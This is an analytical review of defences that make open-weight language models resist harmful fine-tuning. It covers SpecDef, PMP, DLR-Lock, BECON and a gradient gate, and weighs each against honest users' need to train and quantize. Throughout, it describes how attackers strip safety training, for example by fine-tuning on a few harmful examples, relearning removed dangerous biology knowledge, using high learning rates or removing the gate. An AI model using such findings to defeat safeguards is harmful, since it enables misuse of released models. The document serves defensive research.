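A test should cover both full fine-tuning and adapters such as LoRA, which can make only a restricted kind of change to a model. If a defence forced useful training to alter many weights in unrelated ways, a small adapter might make little progress while full fine-tuning, which needs more memory, still worked normally. The reverse might happen if the defence damaged weights that an adapter can easily bypass. The GEM results give one score for each dataset, so they can't show whether the two methods would differ.

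People who train models on home computers often can't do full fine-tuning. A defence that impaired only adapter training would therefore give many honest users a reason to undo it, even if the developer's own test had found no problems.

Finally, a protected model may lose its protection while learning a harmless task well, without the customer knowing. To rule this out, a tester has to check the trained model's answers to harmful requests and then try harmful fine-tuning again. Rosati and colleagues did both after training on each GEM dataset, and the defence mostly held, though it weakened after the news dataset.

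### What TamperBench measures

Different research groups test their defences with different models, data and scores, which makes the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers a common set of tests and free software to run them. The paper tests 21 open-weight models, including some protected ones, against nine methods of weakening a model's safeguards. Eight of these fine-tune the model, while the ninth leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of its input as it runs.

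For almost every combination of model and method, the software tries 40 sets of training options, including learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and between 16 and 1,024 training steps. It covers full fine-tuning and LoRA. It measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful result that meets a condition on utility.

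Utility here means what the model can already do. It is measured mainly with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and an attack may lower the model's score by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit excludes attacks that succeed only by wrecking the model, since a badly damaged model would give a criminal little practical help even if it answered harmful requests. In one case without the limit, the search picked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

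MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable stand-in for a model's other existing abilities. When harmful or harmless fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. None of these scores measures whether a model can learn something new.

Two of TamperBench's nine methods fine-tune the model on harmless data, 1,350 passages from a collection of books called BookCorpus. One uses full fine-tuning and the other uses LoRA. But TamperBench uses these methods to study accidental damage to safeguards, and it scores the trained model on StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro, not on how well it has learned to predict the text of the books. TamperBench also searches for the training options that make the model most harmful, whereas an honest customer would look for those that teach it best.

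As a result, TamperBench can't distinguish a selective defence from one that blocks all training. If a protected model kept its MMLU-Pro score but no fine-tuning could change its behaviour, it would do very well in all eight tests that involve training. Its failure to learn from the books would not count against it. High scores for both safety and utility in TamperBench's main results therefore don't show whether customers could train the model.

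TamperBench's closest result to a measure of trainability comes from a check on T-Vaccine, one of the defences it includes. T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during safety training so that the model learns to withstand harmful changes. To check their version of it, Hossain and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original paper. They fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B on a task with some harmful examples mixed in, and it reached 91.2% accuracy, close to the original 92.4%. They give no score for an unprotected model or for either model before fine-tuning, so the 91.2% could represent a large gain or almost none.

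T-Vaccine also shows why good results after fine-tuning can't replace a test of stability. It cut the MMLU-Pro scores of two newer Llama models from about 40% to about 8% before any further fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the defence's designers may not have meant the model to be used before fine-tuning, since they measured its harmless abilities only afterwards. Someone who downloads such a model to use as is would find it nearly useless.

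TamperBench already has most of what a proper trainability test needs. Its search varies the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning, and the software can test safety afterwards. A tester could give the search a harmless task with plenty of room for improvement, have it look for the highest score on that task instead of the most harmful answers, and run it on the protected and unprotected models with the same number of attempts. The tester would still have to choose the tasks, including some close to the harmful ones, and record each model's score during training as well as at the end.

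## How do defences that block all training work?

Some defences target all further training, including harmless training. They leave a model's answers almost unchanged, but training it further either ruins it or takes far more resources than usual. One example is Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. SpecDef aims to make any learning rate that is high enough to teach the model something also high enough to wreck it.

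### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Each step of gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights. If the slope changes quickly, a long step overshoots the lowest point and lands higher up on the other side, where the slope is steeper. The next step is then even longer, and the loss keeps growing, which is called divergence.

Curvature is how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes it for every pair of weights. If λ is the largest curvature, plain gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate η satisfies

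$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

A toy model with two weights, a and b, outputs their product, ab. The target output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)². When the output is correct, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b². At a = b = 1 the curvature is 2, so the learning rate must stay below 1. At a = 100 and b = 0.01 the output is still 1, so the model behaves the same, but the curvature is about 10,000 and the learning rate must stay below 0.0002.

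Now suppose someone fine-tunes both models to output 1.2, at a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the first model's output moves from 1 to 1.04. In the second model, the gradient for b is 100 times larger, so the same step moves b from 0.01 to 2.01 and the output jumps to 201.

The trainer could lower the learning rate. At 0.0001 the second model reaches 1.2 in a single step, because the large gradient for b makes up for the low rate. So high curvature doesn't slow training if it is the same everywhere that matters. Training slows when other weights have ordinary curvature, because they have to use the same low rate. Suppose the model has a third weight, c, with a curvature of 1 and no connection to the other two. At a learning rate of 0.5, c covers 90% of the distance to its best value in four steps. At 0.0001 it needs about 23,000 steps.

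General results on gradient descent also tie training time to curvature. In the standard guarantee, the number of steps rises with the square of the largest curvature. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that rises with the square root of the largest curvature, so 10,000 times the curvature means 100 times as many steps. These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but some runs finish much sooner, as the single-step example did.

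SpecDef also relies on learning rates having a practical minimum, since otherwise a patient trainer could use a lower rate and accept a slower run. Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so a very small change is lost to rounding. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below 0.000001. If the curvature makes every rate above the minimum unstable, training for longer doesn't help.

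A defender could try to slow training in two other ways. One is to look for weights where training gets stuck at a high loss, but these are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The other is to move the weights further from the values that a harmful task needs. But a pretrained model is already close to good values for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance, including the simple defence in the Llama-2 demonstration, didn't work.

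### Spectral Deformation

In a real model, each layer has a matrix of weights that stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef selects some layers and multiplies their largest singular values by a number the developer chooses, called the multiplier. It also adds a new layer next to each selected one to shrink the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel out, like 100 and 0.01 in the toy model, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding.

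Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature. The bound rises in proportion to a layer's largest singular value, and it also depends on how well the layer's strongest directions line up with those of neighbouring layers. If they line up badly, the bound may be low, so SpecDef raises several singular values in several layers.

Unlike Representation Noising, SpecDef needs no harmful examples and no training run. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

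Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with SpecDef applied to the 25 largest singular values of five randomly chosen layers. One test tried to restore knowledge of dangerous biology to a version of the model from which another method had removed it. The other trained the model on BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful answers. Each test covered five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003, with three runs at each. The step counts run until the model scored above 60% on the unwanted task or diverged, meaning that its perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and it doubles when the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) rises by about 0.69.

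| Multiplier | Relearning dangerous biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passed 60% in 26 to 120 steps on average | Passed 60% in 40 to 293 steps on average |
| 1,000 | All runs diverged at four rates, at least one at the lowest | At least one run diverged at every rate |
| 10,000 | All runs diverged at every rate | At least one run diverged at every rate, and all at the highest |
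| 1,000,000 | All runs diverged at every rate | All runs diverged at every rate |

Training therefore diverged at every learning rate once the multiplier was large enough, but the size needed depended on the task. A multiplier of 2,500 was enough for relearning biology, while 10,000 was too small for harmful fine-tuning, and the next value tested was a million.

A multiplier that is too small can speed up harmful fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the harmful fine-tuning runs ended after 33 steps on average, with a mean harmfulness score of 67%. Without the defence, reaching a similar score took 293 steps. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b trained with LoRA. At the same settings, runs ended after 16 steps with a mean score of 67%, compared with 580 steps for the unprotected model. In both cases perplexity doubled in at least one run, so some of the resulting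 models were damaged. Rosati and colleagues explain that a larger gradient speeds up learning unless it is large enough to cause divergence. A developer would have to find a safe multiplier before release and could not correct a bad choice afterwards.

A high enough multiplier also made training diverge in tests with three optimizers (programs that decide how to change the weights) that adjust to curvature and might be expected to work better. Ten earlier defences all failed under the same kind of testing.

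Another experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from which an earlier method had removed most nudity. After retraining with LoRA, the version without SpecDef produced nudity in 119 of 205 test images on average, and the version with SpecDef produced none. A collapsed model counts as a success in this research, so the retrained model with SpecDef may have been unable to draw anything else either.

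SpecDef does well on stability, because the protected model works normally as long as nobody trains it. With multipliers from 1,000 to 1 billion, Llama's scores on MMLU and three other standard benchmarks changed by at most one point.

### What users of the protected model lose

SpecDef makes the model bigger because every treated layer needs a second layer to cancel the effect of the treatment. When Rosati and colleagues treated every layer of a small model, it grew from 360 million parameters to 876 million. Treating only a few layers adds far fewer parameters. For example, treating five layers with 4,096 outputs each in an 8-billion-parameter model adds about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the total.

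The damage to quantization may matter more. Rosati and colleagues report that quantizing a protected model immediately destroyed its numerical stability. A typical 4-bit format allows only 16 values within a group of weights. If those values have to span −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 133 apart, so all the ordinary weights near 1 round to the same number.

SpecDef seems to stop people from compressing a model as well as training it, although blocking training doesn't have to prevent compression. This affects people who never wanted to train the model, including everyone who relies on quantized copies. Someone with a home computer may have to choose a different model even if they only want to chat.

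SpecDef gives up trainability completely. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions", meaning all kinds of data. Nothing in the method refers to what the model learns. In their experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning, they tried to reteach an image generator Van Gogh's style, which another method had removed. The protected model hadn't recovered the style after 50 passes through the training data.

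They also prove that someone with enough knowledge can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They therefore claim protection only where nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the defence, and expect it to deter people with little skill or money but not a government.

A linear cost might still put off most individuals, but only one person has to pay it and publish the result. If that person spends $10,000 and 2,000 people download the copy, the cost is $5 per download. The proof also shows that a better-tuned version of the same idea would not be prohibitively expensive to undo.

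### Private Mask Pre-Training

SpecDef modifies a finished model. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), which instead builds the block into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

The developer first runs a trial of about 500 steps to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, and lists them in what is called the mask. During the main pretraining run, only the weights in the mask change. The other 30% keep their random starting values, though the model still uses them to compute its answers. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps the mask secret.

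Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups of weights. The trained weights have adapted to the random values of the rest, so disturbing those values can undo some of what the model learned. Wang and colleagues describe this in terms of curvature too. When they moved the model's weights a small distance in a random direction, the loss stayed low if only weights on the secret list moved, but rose steeply if all of them did.

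Their mathematical argument for why fine-tuning should fail is weaker than this measurement. They assume that the loss curves upwards when the frozen weights change, so changing them does damage. But nobody has trained these weights, so some changes to them should also improve the model, and for small steps this direct effect can outweigh the curvature. They acknowledge in the proof sketch that the direct effect could raise or lower the loss. They also define the gain from fine-tuning as an improvement in the pretraining loss, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model cares about the new task. The case for PMP therefore depends on the experiments.

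Wang and colleagues trained two 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch using TinyLlama's design, one with PMP and one without. They then fine-tuned both on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning on four of the tests. The last column gives the PMP model's gain as a share of the unprotected model's gain, calculated in the same way as R for Representation Noising.

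| Test | What the model has to decide | Without PMP, before and after | With PMP, before and after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 50.7, 83.1 | 50.8, 76.0 | 78% |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 50.6, 79.4 | 50.7, 63.8 | 45% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 36.8, 86.5 | 38.7, 78.2 | 80% |
| MNLI (matched) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.8, 71.2 | 32.8, 59.5 | 78% |

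All of these tasks are harmless, so the scores measure how trainable the model remains, but the researchers count a lower score after fine-tuning as a success. For a customer, a fall from 83.1 to 76.0 on film reviews is a real loss, and a fall from 79.4 to 63.8 on QNLI would probably make the model useless for the job. But PMP blocks training only modestly, because the protected model kept more than three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning on three of the four tests and almost half on the other. Results with LoRA were similar, with QNLI at 78.7 without PMP and 62.5 with it. Trying other learning rates or training for longer didn't restore the lost performance.

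Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune either model on harmful data, and neither model had safety training, so there were no refusals to remove. PMP allows so much learning on ordinary tasks that it would be unwise to assume it prevents harmful fine-tuning. Removing refusals can take only a handful of examples, whereas learning to recognise whether a passage answers a question, as QNLI requires, takes many. But PMP might hinder learning on a difficult harmful task as much as it did on QNLI, though this would need testing.

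The claim that PMP preserves the model's original abilities is also hard to judge, because the models had few abilities to preserve. Before fine-tuning, both scored about 50% on SST-2 and QNLI, which is chance level, probably because their pretraining was very short. It consisted of 20,000 updates with 32 passages of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens in total. That is 0.15 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb recommends about 20. Leaving 30% of the weights random might not harm a barely trained model but might do a lot of harm to one that needs all its capacity. It is also unclear whether the frozen weights would be as easy to disturb after a full-length run.

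Unlike SpecDef, PMP lets the developer allow some people to train the model by giving them the mask. These users then change only the weights it lists. In the tests, they did as well as users without the mask or better, though the mask only partly made up for the loss. The mask has to stay secret. Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders couldn't work it out, but they assume that outsiders don't know what share of the weights it covers. Security researchers usually assume instead that an attacker knows everything about a defence except the secret itself.

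### Making all training more expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, adopt that stricter assumption. They argue that SpecDef, PMP and similar methods share a basic difficulty. An informed attacker can detect and reverse a simple rescaling of the weights, but a defender who instead uses training to find weights that resist training faces the same obstacles as the attacker. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, gradient descent couldn't find weights with very high curvature that still gave the same outputs, although such weights exist.

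DLR-Lock is a defence that relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A program running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a program training it has to keep or recompute them to work out the gradients. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks with chains of 140 to 150 very thin layers. Each chain has about as many parameters as the block it replaces and imitates its outputs, but training it requires storing or recomputing many more intermediate results.

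Sakamoto and colleagues tested the defence by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on Wikipedia text. The unprotected model reached the protected model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. The protected model also needed a third more computation per token, so they estimate that it took at least 6.4 times as much computation overall. With unoptimized software it took 109 times as much computing time, but they say this overstates the difference for a well-equipped attacker. The protected model never reached the unprotected one's best loss, and at the highest learning rate it diverged while the unprotected model trained normally. The defence therefore fails the trainability condition on both speed and final performance.

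It also does worse than SpecDef on stability. The model's MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 55.9% to 50.7%. The losses were smaller when the developer had the model's own pretraining data. With the strongest setting, the 8-billion-parameter version also took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long to process a prompt, depending on the prompt's length.

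Slowing all training by the same factor may hurt honest users more than attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse existing safeguards. Suppose this takes five minutes on an unprotected model, and a company's harmless training job takes two days. If both take 6.4 times as long, the attacker waits 32 minutes and the company almost 13 days. At 109 times, the attacker waits nine hours and the company seven months. The difference is smaller if the attacker wants to teach the model a difficult new skill, which may need as much data as the company's job.

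Sakamoto and colleagues also recognise that one person could recover an unlocked model and pass it on. They estimate that this would take about as many resources as applying the defence did, and that outsiders would be at a disadvantage without data similar to the developer's. This result is more encouraging than the one for SpecDef, but it comes from small models.

### The case for blocking all training

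The best argument for these defences is that the developer doesn't have to foresee which harms to block. Wang and colleagues object that most earlier methods need examples of the harmful data or a description of the harmful task, while a developer who publishes a model can't know what people will train it for. A selective defence built around violence and animal abuse may do nothing about fraud. A defence that blocks all training resists every kind of harmful data, including data disguised as harmless. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that fine-tuning becomes more expensive for harmless users, because it also becomes more expensive with any malicious dataset.

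The argument holds only for harm that requires training the model itself. Rosati and colleagues mention two other risks that a total block on training doesn't prevent. If the model already has a dangerous ability when the developer releases it, someone may be able to draw it out with a cleverly worded prompt. Someone could also use the model's answers to train another model.

Wang and colleagues also want to protect the developer's investment. Training a large model is expensive, and once the weights are public, other companies can adapt them cheaply and earn money that might have gone to the developer. Someone could also train the model to produce extremist or violent material, which might damage the developer's reputation or get it into legal trouble. These commercial reasons could lead a company to adopt a defence that it would otherwise see no benefit in. They apply best to companies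 that sell fine-tuning themselves. A company that releases weights to attract users would make them much less attractive by blocking training.

A law against removing a technical block could reinforce it. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper on SpecDef by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, compares the method to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music, and to the laws against breaking those locks. The American rules on unlocking phones came from a law of this kind. A similar rule for models could discourage companies from using unlocked copies and give hosting sites a reason to remove them. It would do little to stop anonymous users, and the phone case suggests that honest users would resent it.

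Rosati and colleagues think the most practical use is preventing accidents, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. A company might train a model to answer customers' questions and not notice that it has also become more willing to help with fraud. With SpecDef, the same training would obviously break the model, so the company wouldn't deploy it.

That is a benefit, particularly for a developer worried about liability, but the company still has no model to answer its customers' questions. It will probably train a different one, whose refusals may weaken in the same way. Blocking all training prevents such accidents only if the company gives up on fine-tuning or finds a model it can train safely.

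## Can harmful training be slowed without slowing the rest?

SpecDef raises curvature for every kind of data, so it also slows training for a company that only wants to train a model on customers' questions. To slow only harmful training, researchers have tried reshaping the loss around harmful data and stopping the gradients that harmful examples produce. Both approaches require a difference between harmful and harmless data that the developer can measure inside the model.

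### Making only the harmful task slow

The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Each step multiplies the error in a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. A rate low enough for the steepest direction is far too low for the flattest. With the best fixed rate, the error in the worst case shrinks at each step by the factor

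$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

At κ = 10 the factor is about 0.82, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 23 steps. At κ = 1,000 the factor is 0.998 and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps. A developer who could give the harmful task a condition number of 1,000 and the harmless one a condition number of 10 would make harmful training about 100 times slower than harmless training.

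In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to slow harmful training without slowing the rest, for a simple kind of fine-tuning. Their model has a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of the features. Fine-tuning trains a new classifier and leaves the extractor unchanged, so the developer can slow training on a task by choosing which features the extractor produces.

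In the theory, the extractor is simply a matrix θ. If the matrix X holds the inputs used for fine-tuning, one example per row, the Hessian of the squared error is, up to a constant,

$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top X^\top X\, \theta$$

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. In the harmless data, the first number varies a lot and the second very little, so XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the harmful data, the two diagonal entries are swapped, so both tasks have a condition number of 100. If the developer divides the first number in every input by 10, the harmless entries become 1 and 1, which lowers the condition number to 1 and makes training easier. The harmful entries become 0.01 and 100, which raises the condition number to 10,000 and makes training much harder.

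Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions. The condition number of the harmful task must be much larger with the released features than with the raw inputs. The condition number of the original task, which the developer trained the model for, must be no larger with the released features than with the raw inputs. The model must still do well on the original task.

To find such features, they add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a Hessian with singular values σ, which here are the same as the curvatures, the penalties are

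$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

The bar stands for an average. R_well applies to the original task and is zero only when all the curvatures are equal, so lowering it evens them out. R_ill applies to the harmful task and shrinks as the gap between the average and the smallest curvature grows, so lowering it spreads the curvatures apart. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty alone moves the condition number in the intended direction. In training, each step combines both penalties with the ordinary loss, which the proof doesn't cover, so the developer has to find a good balance by trial.

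### House prices, digits and cars

The "harmful" tasks in the experiments are harmless stand-ins, such as predicting house sale prices. The table shows the factor by which the defence multiplied each condition number. The baseline is the raw inputs for the linear models, and the same network before the defence for ResNet18 and ViT, two image-recognition networks.

| Model | Original task | Stand-in for the harmful task | Harmful task's condition number | Original task's condition number |
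|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size of a house's lot | Sale price | × 18.9 | × 0.05 |
| Linear | One handwritten digit | Another digit | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet photographs | Models of car | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet photographs | Country where a photo was taken | × 3.3 | × 0.40 |
| ViT | ImageNet photographs | Models of car | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |
| ViT | ImageNet photographs | Country where a photo was taken | × 20.9 | × 0.70 |

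The harmful task became harder and the original task easier in every row. This result depends on a term that protects harmless training. When Zheng and colleagues used only R_ill on the house data, the harmful task's condition number rose 90-fold and the original task's rose 72-fold, making both tasks harder almost equally.

The effect is small in some of the real networks. For ResNet18 and cars, a condition number 2.4 times as large means roughly 2.4 times as many steps in the worst case, which would be a minor obstacle. The network's accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. ViT did much better, and its accuracy rose slightly.

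The theory also covers much less than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes weights throughout it, so the features don't stay as the developer shaped them. Even in the linear setting, a high condition number delays only people who use gradient descent, because a textbook formula gives the best classifier directly.

The experiments are a weak test of trainability because their only harmless task is the original one, which the model has already learned. Customers want to teach a model something new, and R_well doesn't help with a new task unless that task's data happen to vary in much the same way as the original data.

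### Why a large condition number may not be enough

The standard formula for convergence gives an upper limit on the error that remains after each step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error can fall quickly even when this limit falls slowly.

The loss ½(1,000a² + b²) has a condition number of 1,000. At a = b = 1 the loss is 500.5, and nearly all of it comes from a. With a learning rate of 0.001, one gradient descent step takes a to zero and the loss falls to 0.5. The other weight, b, needs thousands more steps to get close to zero, but this barely matters because the first step has already removed 99.9% of the loss.

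If training starts at a = 0 and b = 31.6 instead, the loss is about the same, but one step removes only 0.2% of it. The condition number hasn't changed. What has changed is the length of the gradient, which was 1,000 at the first starting point and is 31.6 at this one. On a bowl-shaped loss, one step can't lower the loss by more than the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient:

$$L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_{t+1}) \le \eta\, \lVert \nabla L(\theta_t) \rVert^2$$

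Nguyen and colleagues therefore aim to put the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but almost flat. They prove a lower limit on the harmful loss after a given number of training steps, and this limit is higher when the condition number is large and the gradients are small. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and steps that use all the data at once. Neither assumption holds when people fine-tune language models, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

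Their defence, BECON, starts from ordinary safety training on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and adds three terms to its loss:

$$L = \ell_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\, g_{\min}^2 - \lambda_3\, g_{\max}^2$$

The first term, ℓ_align, is the safety training. ℓ_plateau measures how much the harmful loss would fall after one small step of harmful training, with extra weight on the examples whose loss changes most. The last two terms stand in for the condition number, because a language model's Hessian is far too large to compute. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a rough measure of curvature. It then lowers the smallest of these, g_min², and raises the largest, g_max². Raising the largest gradient works against flattening the loss, but the developer gives the g_max²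 term much less weight (0.1, against 5 for the plateau term).

None of these terms refers to harmless fine-tuning. BECON has no counterpart to R_well and relies on harmless data producing gradients that these terms do not affect.

Nguyen and colleagues tested which terms matter by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in. With ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The figure was 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau alone and 3.7% with both. These results fit the theory well, but those for other models fit less well. For Qwen3-4B on the same task, the condition-number terms alone did better than the full method, at 3.1% against 4.8%. The earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, adapted directly to language models, did not reduce harmful answers compared with ordinary safety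 training.

### Does BECON spare harmless training?

The mathematics test is also some of the best evidence that a defence can be selective, because the same training run included both harmful and harmless tasks. After training, the BECON model solved 15.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 10.9% for the model with ordinary safety training, and it had learned far less of the harmful task.

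Attackers can also train an openly released model on harmful data alone. The table compares BECON with Representation Noising, the earlier defence that scrambles a model's activations for harmful answers. It shows the percentage of malicious prompts that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully after this training under each defence.

| Passes through the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
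| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |
| Representation Noising | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |

BECON holds for about ten passes and has mostly failed by 50. The learning rate matters just as much, with the figure rising from 1.0% at 0.00001 to 34% at 0.00005 and 48% at 0.0001. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Booster, an older defence that limits the effect of a single harmful step without trying to change curvature, did slightly better than BECON at most training lengths. So it isn't clear that the condition-number terms add much when an attacker controls the training.

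Most of these figures come from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-pass test with three random seeds, BECON averaged 25.6% and varied little, while Representation Noising ranged from 15.7% to 44.4%. Under full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the BECON model stayed below 6% for up to five passes, but without an unprotected model for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that is due to the defence.

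After harmless fine-tuning, the BECON model was 93.5% accurate at judging film reviews, against 93.9% for a model without such a defence. At sorting news articles, it was 88.5% accurate against 84.1%. In mathematics it was 16.0% accurate against 18.2%, a loss of about an eighth. That loss may not come from the plateau or the curvature, since a model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.2% in mathematics in another comparison without harmful data.

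These results suggest that BECON is at least partly selective, but final scores at one learning rate can't show whether the protected model learned more slowly. The defence also lowered accuracy before any fine-tuning, from 76.3% to 71.7% on a set of easy science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of everyday common sense.

Film reviews, news and school maths problems, like the GEM tasks, have little in common with the harmful data. A separate experiment came closer to testing the harder case, where harmful and harmless material are similar. Nguyen and colleagues added BECON's terms to a method that removes knowledge of dangerous biology from a model, then retrained the model on 60 examples of the removed knowledge. It answered 36% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63% without BECON. A good test of trainability would be to teach the same model harmless biology and measure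 how quickly it learns.

### A gate for gradients

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) inserts a layer after a model's last ordinary layer. The inserted layer passes gradients from permitted examples back to the earlier layers but blocks gradients from prohibited ones, so the earlier layers can't learn from the prohibited examples.

The developer first runs harmful questions and answers through the model, records the activations, and looks for directions that these activations hardly use. A matrix W picks out the part of any activation h that lies in those directions. The gate then measures how large a share that part is:

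$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose activations consist of three numbers and the harmful examples never use the third. A harmful activation such as (3, 4, 0) has r = 0, and a harmless one such as (3, 4, 2) has r = 0.37. The gate blocks the gradient if r is at or below a threshold that the developer sets before release, and otherwise lets it through.

In its pure form, the method needs no threshold. The inserted layer multiplies h by the number hWhᵀ, and every term of the resulting gradient contains hW, so the gradient is zero when hW is zero. When h is (3, 4, 2), the multiplier is 4. A second component calculates the multiplier from the layer's output and divides by it, so the model's answers stay the same.

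But each new harmful example tends to use some directions that the earlier ones did not. In the tests, the pure form ran out of unused directions after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and the dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore choose the directions that harmful examples use least, and add the threshold.

The gate was tested on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three datasets, by fine-tuning the last five layers on about 100 harmful examples. With the gate, the success rate of harmful requests didn't change for any of the six model-dataset pairs. On JailbreakBench, it stayed at 1% for the gated Llama but rose from 1% to 74% for the unprotected Llama.

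That result looks better than any of BECON's, but the test was much easier. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the gate blocked every harmful example in the developer's collection, and the attacker's examples came from the same collection. If no gradients get through, the layers behind the gate don't change, so the answers don't either. The result mostly confirms that the gate works as built, and provides little evidence of how it would handle harmful data that the developer has never seen.

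### What gets through the gate

At this strict threshold, the gate let through all the harmless examples in the JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench tests. With BeaverTails, it let through 79% of them for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Huang and colleagues note that harmless examples from BeaverTails are harder to tell from harmful ones than examples from Alpaca are. Alpaca is the general set of instructions used in the Representation Noising tests.

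The 31% of examples that are blocked are the ones that look most like harmful data, and they may be the reason for the training. A hospital could fine-tune a model on thousands of questions and find that it had learned about appointments and diets but nothing about poisons. Losing the blocked examples might matter very little to a customer if the rest teach the same thing.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether harmless training weakens the gate. They trained the models on Alpaca for four passes and checked every 20 steps what share of harmless examples would still get through if the gate blocked 95% of the harmful ones. In five of the six cases the share stayed at 95% or higher, and in the sixth it stayed above 75%. However, they adjusted the threshold at each check, which a developer can't do after release.

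In another experiment they kept the threshold fixed and trained Qwen on data that they describe as benign but unlike the data used to set it. At the start, the gate passed 79% of harmless examples and blocked all the harmful ones. The outcome depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Harmless examples that pass after training | Harmful examples that the gate blocks after training |
|---|---|---|
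| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

At the middle rate, the customer's own training made the gate stricter, so the next round of harmless training would be harder. At the highest rate, well within the range TamperBench searches, training disabled the gate altogether.

All these experiments measure how many gradients get through. The model can't learn anything unless some do, but the number doesn't show how well it learned a harmless task.

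### Who keeps the gate locked?

The gate must stay in place to protect the model. Huang and colleagues assume a "partially protected release", in which people can train most of the weights but a small part remains as the developer made it. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain that part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

An ordinary open release gives no such assurance, because attackers can change the architecture and choose the software that controls where gradients go. The model's abilities also don't depend on the gate, because the second component cancels the gate's effect on the answers.

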